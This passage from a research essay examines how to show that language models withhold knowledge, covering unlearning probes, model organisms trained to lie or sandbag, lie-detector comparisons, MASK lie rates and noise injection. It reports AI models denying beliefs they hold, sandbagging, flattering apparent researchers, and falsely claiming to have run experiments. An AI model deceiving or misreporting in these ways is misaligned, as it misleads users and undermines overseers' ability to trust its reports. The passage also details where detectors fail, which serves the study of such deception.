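A probe may also find nothing for a technical reason. In Gemma-3, recognition was only 38.9% because a few hidden-state dimensions had much larger values than the rest. It rose to 73.5% when Dingeto put all the dimensions on a common scale. RMU deliberately disturbs hidden states, so a low score afterwards could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model now stores it in a form the probe cannot read.

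In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built models whose knowledge was known for certain, to find out which measures to trust. He taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people, then tried to make them forget 48 of those birthplaces. For comparison, he trained other copies without those 48 facts. He also made "suppressed" models by applying NPO only to the upper layers, so the lower layers processed every input exactly as before.

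The suppressed models and the never-taught ones answered questions about the 48 people equally badly, even when Kaleem reworded the questions, but linear probes separated them well. He then fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten facts and measured how much it improved on the other half. A model that relearns facts nobody has taught it again must have kept some trace of them. These are the AUCs for separating each type of model from a never-taught one, for Qwen3-0.6B except where noted:

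| Model | Probe at the last layer | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed in the upper layers | 0.83–0.88 | 0.65–0.80 (both models) |
| NPO on the whole model | 0.57–0.62 | 0.58–0.61 |
| RMU | 0.50 | 0.82 |

On the probe, the RMU model scored no differently from a model that had never learned the facts, yet it relearned them much more readily. Kaleem reports the same conflict for NPO when each result is scaled against those of the reference models, though the AUCs alone do not show it because they are about the same for both measures. Kaleem's probe predicts a city from the end of a prompt and does not compare options, so Dingeto's method might behave differently. Still, the RMU result is a strong reason not to treat a failed probe as proof of erasure. Dingeto also accepts that further training may bring unlearned knowledge back.

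A recognition test also cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge a model never had, because the probe finds nothing in either case. Kaleem found a difference in the output probabilities. Every unlearned model gave a person's true birthplace a much lower probability than the never-taught model did, and missing knowledge alone would not make the right city especially unlikely. The average gap was 8 natural log units for RMU, a factor of about 3,000, and between 23 and 46 for NPO. Some of this was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probabilities for people that no model had learned about, but the drop was larger for people whose facts had been unlearned. The test requires a similar model that never saw the facts, and training one is usually too expensive for a large model.

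A model withholds a fact only if it is able to report it, and the suppressed models may not meet this requirement. Their lower layers still contain the facts, and training aimed at those facts keeps them out of the answers, but rewording the question did not bring them back. Unless some other prompt can, these models are not withholding the facts in this sense.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

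The examiner in a Concealed Information Test needs a list that includes the true detail, but does not always need to know which item it is. Ben-Shakhar describes a "searching" version that Japanese police use to look for things such as a hidden weapon. In one laboratory study of planned attacks, this version detected 10 of 12 people who knew the details, with no false positives. Similarly, D can flag a wrong answer without an answer key, as long as the right answer is among the options.

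For open questions, Dingeto builds the list of candidates by sampling answers from the model under ordinary conditions and under conditions that encourage it to reveal what it knows. On trivia questions where an honest model had produced right and wrong candidates, the method chose a right one 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance. With a model trained to sandbag, it chose correctly 74% of the time, but a method that used only the text was correct 68% of the time, so most of this success did not require access to the model's knowledge. The method also cannot test an answer that the model never produces when sampled, such as Gemma's "Volvo Buses".

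A model can pick out an answer it didn't know if the options give it clues. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked GPT-4o who had written each of 9,108 academic papers. For papers with two citations or fewer, it could name almost none of the author teams unaided. Choosing from four teams in the same field, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. It may have recognised who wrote the paper, or matched the title to what it knew about the researchers' specialities. Making the test harder lowered recognition in one case but left it far above chance.

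In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first.

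Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. Another comparison in the study avoids this problem. Models did worse on reversed questions, such as naming the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of naming the club where Oasis played its first gig. With multiple-choice options, the reversed questions were no longer harder.

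Training can widen the gap by accident. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for a specialised subject lowered its accuracy on open trivia questions from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests covered different facts from the trivia questions, so this does not prove that the model could still recognise the answers it had stopped giving. But a developer who saw only the trivia scores might suspect sandbagging, even though nobody had trained the model to hide anything.

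A test midway between recognition and free recall gives the model only the start of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token, lets the model continue, and compares the result with its continuations from equally probable first tokens of wrong answers. Completing the answer shows more than choosing it from a list, but it doesn't show that the model could have reported the answer unaided.

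The difference between recognising an answer and producing it matters less for multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge, because the prompt already contains the answer and the model only has to give its letter. If a model recognises the right option and has chosen it under another prompt, it could have chosen it on the test too. For an open question, recognition alone shows only that the model might confirm the answer if someone else suggested it.

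## What evidence shows that a model is withholding?

A recognition test can show that a model's answer differs from the option its hidden states favour, but a fault could cause the difference as easily as a policy. To conclude that the model is withholding, a researcher has to show four things:

- The model has the knowledge and uses it, according to a test that does not rely on the suspect answer.
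- It can report the knowledge in another condition, one that does not supply any part of the answer.
- Its silence changes with an instruction, an incentive or a trained policy aimed at that knowledge.
- Nothing simpler explains the silence equally well.

Recognition probes and scores far below chance mainly help with the first condition. The last one requires a separate check for each rival explanation:

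| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Threshold: the model demands more evidence before it says yes | Read the logit margin, or use a forced choice |
| Format: the model misreads the task or uses the wrong labels | Change the labels, and ask about harmless topics in the same format |
| Retrieval: the fact does not come up under this prompt | Look for the fact in the reasoning or hidden states behind the suspect answer |
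| Role-play: the model speaks as a character, and nobody takes its words as its own answer | Ask again outside the role, and find out who would rely on the statement |

### A model that hides the user's gender

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute built a case that comes close to meeting all four conditions. They adapted the gender secret of Cywiński and colleagues to Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. In a system prompt, they told Qwen that the user was female and instructed it to use this fact where relevant but deny knowing it. They had another model edit Qwen's responses for consistency, then trained Qwen on the edited responses without the system prompt.

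The trained model clearly used the information. When a user asked it to translate an account of a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". Cooney and colleagues also trained a version that treated the user as male. They tested both versions on questions unlike those in training, where the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. The models answered according to the trained gender 78% of the time on average. They could often have given an acceptable answer without using the user's gender, so they may have had the information more often than that.

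When a user asked whether the model believed they were male or female, it also wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny this, then told the user it had no such information. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training responses included similar reasoning, which the model may have learned as a script. The translations matter because they show the model using the belief outside that script.

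The effect of the policy is harder to show by experiment. An ordinary copy of Qwen would also say, truthfully, that it does not know the user's gender, so comparing the two models' answers would not show whether the policy had an effect. The evidence for the policy is that the researchers wrote it and trained the model to follow it. An auditor without that record would need to compare the model with a copy that had the same belief but was not trained to deny it, and would expect that copy to answer "female".

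Explanations other than withholding fit the evidence poorly. The model states the fact without hedging in its reasoning just before the denial, which rules out a strict threshold for reporting or a failure to retrieve the fact. It also discusses the user's question in its reasoning, so it did not misread the task. Role-play is harder to dismiss because the training responses came from a model following a prompt. But the user asks sincerely and sees no sign of a role, so the denial keeps the information from someone who would rely on it.

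### Secrets that may only be habits

Many model organisms do not clearly meet even the first condition. A model fine-tuned to say the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven open-weight families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

Cywiński and colleagues also trained models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and others to follow an encoded instruction while denying that they could decode it. The training data never contained the word or the decoded instruction, yet the hints pointed to only one word. Cooney and colleagues still find it hard to rule out that these models learned a pattern of responses without representing the secret. Taylor and colleagues doubted that their own password-locked models had any concept of sandbagging.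 The evidence of belief was best for the gender models, but on the new questions the original female version assumed a male user 23% of the time.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms with seven kinds of hidden behaviour, and kept only responses whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. One kind of organism underperforms on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. When the researchers gave it unfamiliar problems, such as a hedge-fund interview puzzle that disguised the mathematics in words, its reasoning mentioned underperforming 94% of the time.

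This method has a limit that the researchers call circularity. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test set can contain only lies that the researchers could already detect somehow, and it leaves out the best-hidden ones.

### Lie detectors on prompted and trained lies

The researchers used these organisms to compare four lie detectors. The first is a judge, a second language model that reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning, and grades how likely the first model is to have lied. The Apollo probe, designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, averages its score over the tokens of the answer. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the hidden state at the point where the model answers yes or no to whether its last message was a lie. The fourth detector uses only the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated yes/no questions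 posed after the suspect answer.

All four detectors worked fairly well when a prompt told the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters on trivia that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

They did much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.5 is chance.

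| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.52, but its AUC of 0.75 means that it still tended to score lies above honest answers. The researchers had set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses, which suited the organisms badly. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The choice of threshold therefore explains much of the drop in balanced accuracy, although the fall in AUC from 0.91 to 0.75 is a real loss of sensitivity.

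The detectors also failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave the gender secret in a prompt to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions stayed at chance, while the Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85. The first two evidently cannot detect this kind of lie, whether it comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the Did-You-Lie probe.

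The judge did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score overstates how well it detects withholding, because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. Responses whose reasoning didn't reveal it would be excluded from the test, and the judge would probably miss them too.

Studies often find that detectors generalise poorly. According to Cooney and colleagues, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar probes performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Kretschmar and colleagues found detectors near chance in many settings. Small choices in the analysis can also inflate a result. The Apollo probe was originally reported to catch 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but the figure fell to 73% after Cooney and colleagues corrected an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold.

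### False confessions and false labels

A confession alone doesn't show that a model was withholding, because some models confess to things that are not true. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, the usual base for model organisms, 22 questions about hidden objectives and training. It gave four false confessions, one of them to having a hidden objective. It also falsely claimed three of 11 sandbagging behaviours, whereas Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models claimed none. On questions about four specific hidden behaviours, it confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. A confession from a Llama organism is therefore weak evidence until researchers have compared the organism's confession rate with the ordinary model's.

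An organism built on the same Llama model was no more reliable. It was trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. When asked, it said it had a hidden objective but denied having a secret one. It also denied being trained to exploit these biases, and falsely claimed to have a secret plan to take over the world. Its denials are poor evidence of withholding because it may be unable to report its objective.

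Errors in an answer key can also lead researchers to label a correct answer as a lie. In one test from Kretschmar and colleagues, a model counts as lying if it answers a question about dangerous knowledge correctly under harmless wordings but wrongly when the prompt suggests that a correct answer would do harm. Such lies would be a good example of training that suppresses a topic. But when Cooney and colleagues had a model without refusal training check the answer key, it disagreed with the key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers.

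### Comparing a belief with a statement under pressure

Researchers can give ordinary models, which have no documented secret, a reason to misstate a fact they know. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,500 such situations. Each pairs a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, with a pressure prompt that makes a false statement useful, for instance in a press release.

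The researchers ask about the same fact neutrally in separate conversations. They ask the question three times and, for yes/no facts, add two related questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief, B. Another language model extracts the claim, S, that the model made under pressure. The response is a lie if S ≠ B and honest if S = B. A model that wrongly believes the rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest.

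Among the models tested in 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60).

The benchmark's honesty score is 1 − P(lie), so it also rewards a model for evading the question or having no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 percentage points of Claude's score must have come from evasions, refusals and cases where it had no consistent belief. Some of the evasions may have been withholding, if the model had stated the fact freely when nothing was at stake. Ren and colleagues set out to measure false statements, not omissions, so the lie rate doesn't show how often models withhold.

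More recent scores are much higher. The top score on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page, which uses 500 private examples, is 96.3%. Evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses across models, so even a model with that score may be explicitly honest only 61% to 71% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of a 2026 Anthropic report, gives scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Opus 4.6.

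MASK meets the first two conditions fairly well, since the neutral answers show that the model has the belief and can state it. The pressure prompt gives the model an incentive. It is less certain that the model retrieves the belief under pressure, because a model writing a long press release may not recall a fact it gave in another conversation. This doubt does not apply to the 27% of private examples where the system prompt states the fact and encourages the model to tell the user something else.

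Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, after removing the pressure, whether its earlier statement had been truthful. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had labelled honest or lying. This supports the labels, but it does not show that GPT-4o recognised the lie while telling it. GPT-4o could have read the statement afterwards and compared it with the information it had, as any informed observer could.

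### Role-play and the audience

Role-play is the hardest explanation to rule out for these results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more willing to follow system prompts that asked for conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing. It recognised in its reasoning that the claims were false, but judged the request low in harm and complied.

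The model plainly had the knowledge but departed from it because of an instruction. Whether it withheld anything depends on who receives the text. It withholds nothing from a user who asks for a conspiracy monologue as entertainment, but it withholds an answer it could have given from a user who sincerely asks whether astronauts landed on the moon, unaware of the system prompt. The two replies might be identical, so a judge that reads only the model's words cannot tell the two cases apart.

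xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* takes one approach to this problem. It uses a regraded version of MASK that does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously, and knowingly, playing a role. The dishonesty rate was 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. An earlier xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a rate of 71.9% on MASK, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The models differ as well as the grading, so the regrading may explain little or much of the change. To find out, xAI would have to publish both scores for the same responses.

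### Disturbing the policy with noise

Another way to test the third condition is to damage the model slightly and see whether its ability returns. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers to models' weights. If a model is already performing as well as it can, this noise should only make it worse. If it is underperforming, the noise may disrupt whatever suppresses its ability before destroying the ability itself.

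They increased the noise in about 100 small steps, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and calculated

φ = m / b,

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with noise. Choosing the best of so many scores pushes φ slightly above 1 even for an ordinary model, so the comparison with a normal version is essential. These are some of their results:

| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | φ, normal | φ, underperforming |
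|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, dangerous knowledge | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B, dangerous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The largest ratio, Phi-3-medium's φ of 10.29, is not the best evidence of withholding, because guessing could account for part of it. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the model must have started below 10%. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and consistent with its prompt to get most answers wrong. Noise that turned its answers into guesses would have raised the score at least 2.5-fold without recovering any knowledge. Researchers should therefore check that the new score is above chance. Lucky guessing is not a plausible explanation for the mathematics result, because those questions are not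 multiple choice.

The result most relevant to withholding comes from a test of Mistral Large. The researchers told the model to do its best, but during the task it read in a file that a model that did too well on the mathematics would not be deployed. In the comparison condition, it read that a model that did poorly would not be deployed. The questions and the instruction were the same in both conditions, so the change in incentive accounts for the difference in performance. Adding noise then recovered the lost performance, although the researchers ran this test only once.

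A rise in score after noise is added shows only that the model had an ability it was not using. By shifting the margins, noise might improve the accuracy of a model like the small logic model that answers YES to everything, without disturbing any policy of withholding. A flat score does not show that the ability is absent, since the noise may damage the ability as quickly as it damages whatever suppresses it.

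### Is a policy enough, or must there be an intention?

Researchers disagree about what a claim of dishonesty requires. Ren and colleagues follow a philosophical definition in which a liar intends the listener to believe the false statement. Cooney and colleagues require only that the model makes a false statement and believes, in that same context, that it is false. They note that others count a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context. Tice and colleagues count underperformance as sandbagging only if someone initiated it, but this can be the developer.

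Evidence of withholding should arguably include evidence of intention, partly because intention helps predict what a model will do. A model that aims to keep someone ignorant should find new ways to do so when circumstances change, while a model that withholds out of trained habit may stop outside the situations that produced the habit. Cooney and colleagues argue that the most dangerous forms of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal across many contexts, so that it can pursue a coherent strategy without being caught. A single harmful act might be a one-time mistake, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again.

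The argument for looking only at a model's policy is that researchers can test it. Even Ren and colleagues chose situations in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, and treated the intention as part of the situation rather than measuring it. A policy that depends on the audience is visible in behaviour. One of the model organisms in *Did you lie?* gives uncritical praise when the user seems to be an Anthropic researcher and balanced feedback to everyone else. Showing it the same work under both conditions would reveal which criticisms it leaves out when the user seems to be a researcher. This test works whether or not the model has any aim in leaving them out, and the person who receives the praise is equally misinformed.

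Withholding, as defined here, requires only the policy, but an experimenter can get some evidence about aims by telling the gender model that the user already knows it has the information. A model with a fixed habit of denial should still deny having it, whereas a model trying to keep the user ignorant would have less reason to. The response would not prove an intention, but it would show whether the policy depends on what the user knows.

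### From model organisms to ordinary models

The main objection to relying on model organisms is that their secrets may be unlike any that arise in ordinary training. Cooney and colleagues accept that their organisms probably still resemble models following a system prompt, and that lying could emerge at other stages of training with different internal signs. They built all their organisms from two closely related models and trained none of the organisms to evade the detectors.

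These doubts affect a detector's successes more than its failures. A detector that works on model organisms may have learned something peculiar to their training, but missing a known lie still demonstrates a weakness, provided the organism really holds the belief it is supposed to be hiding. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other auditing methods.

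With ordinary models, the conditions are much harder to meet. In the Anthropic report, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote a computer opponent for a browser game and said that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs". It had no tools for running code, so the claim was false. A natural language autoencoder described the model as inventing the experiment, which suggests that the model registered the falsehood. But Šekrst and Geld's doubts about such descriptions apply here too, and the episode doesn't show why the model claimed a result it didn't have. A researcher making a case for withholding would have to ask the model separately whether it had run the code, then vary how much the prompt rewarded a tested answer and check whether the false claim appeared or disappeared as the reward changed.
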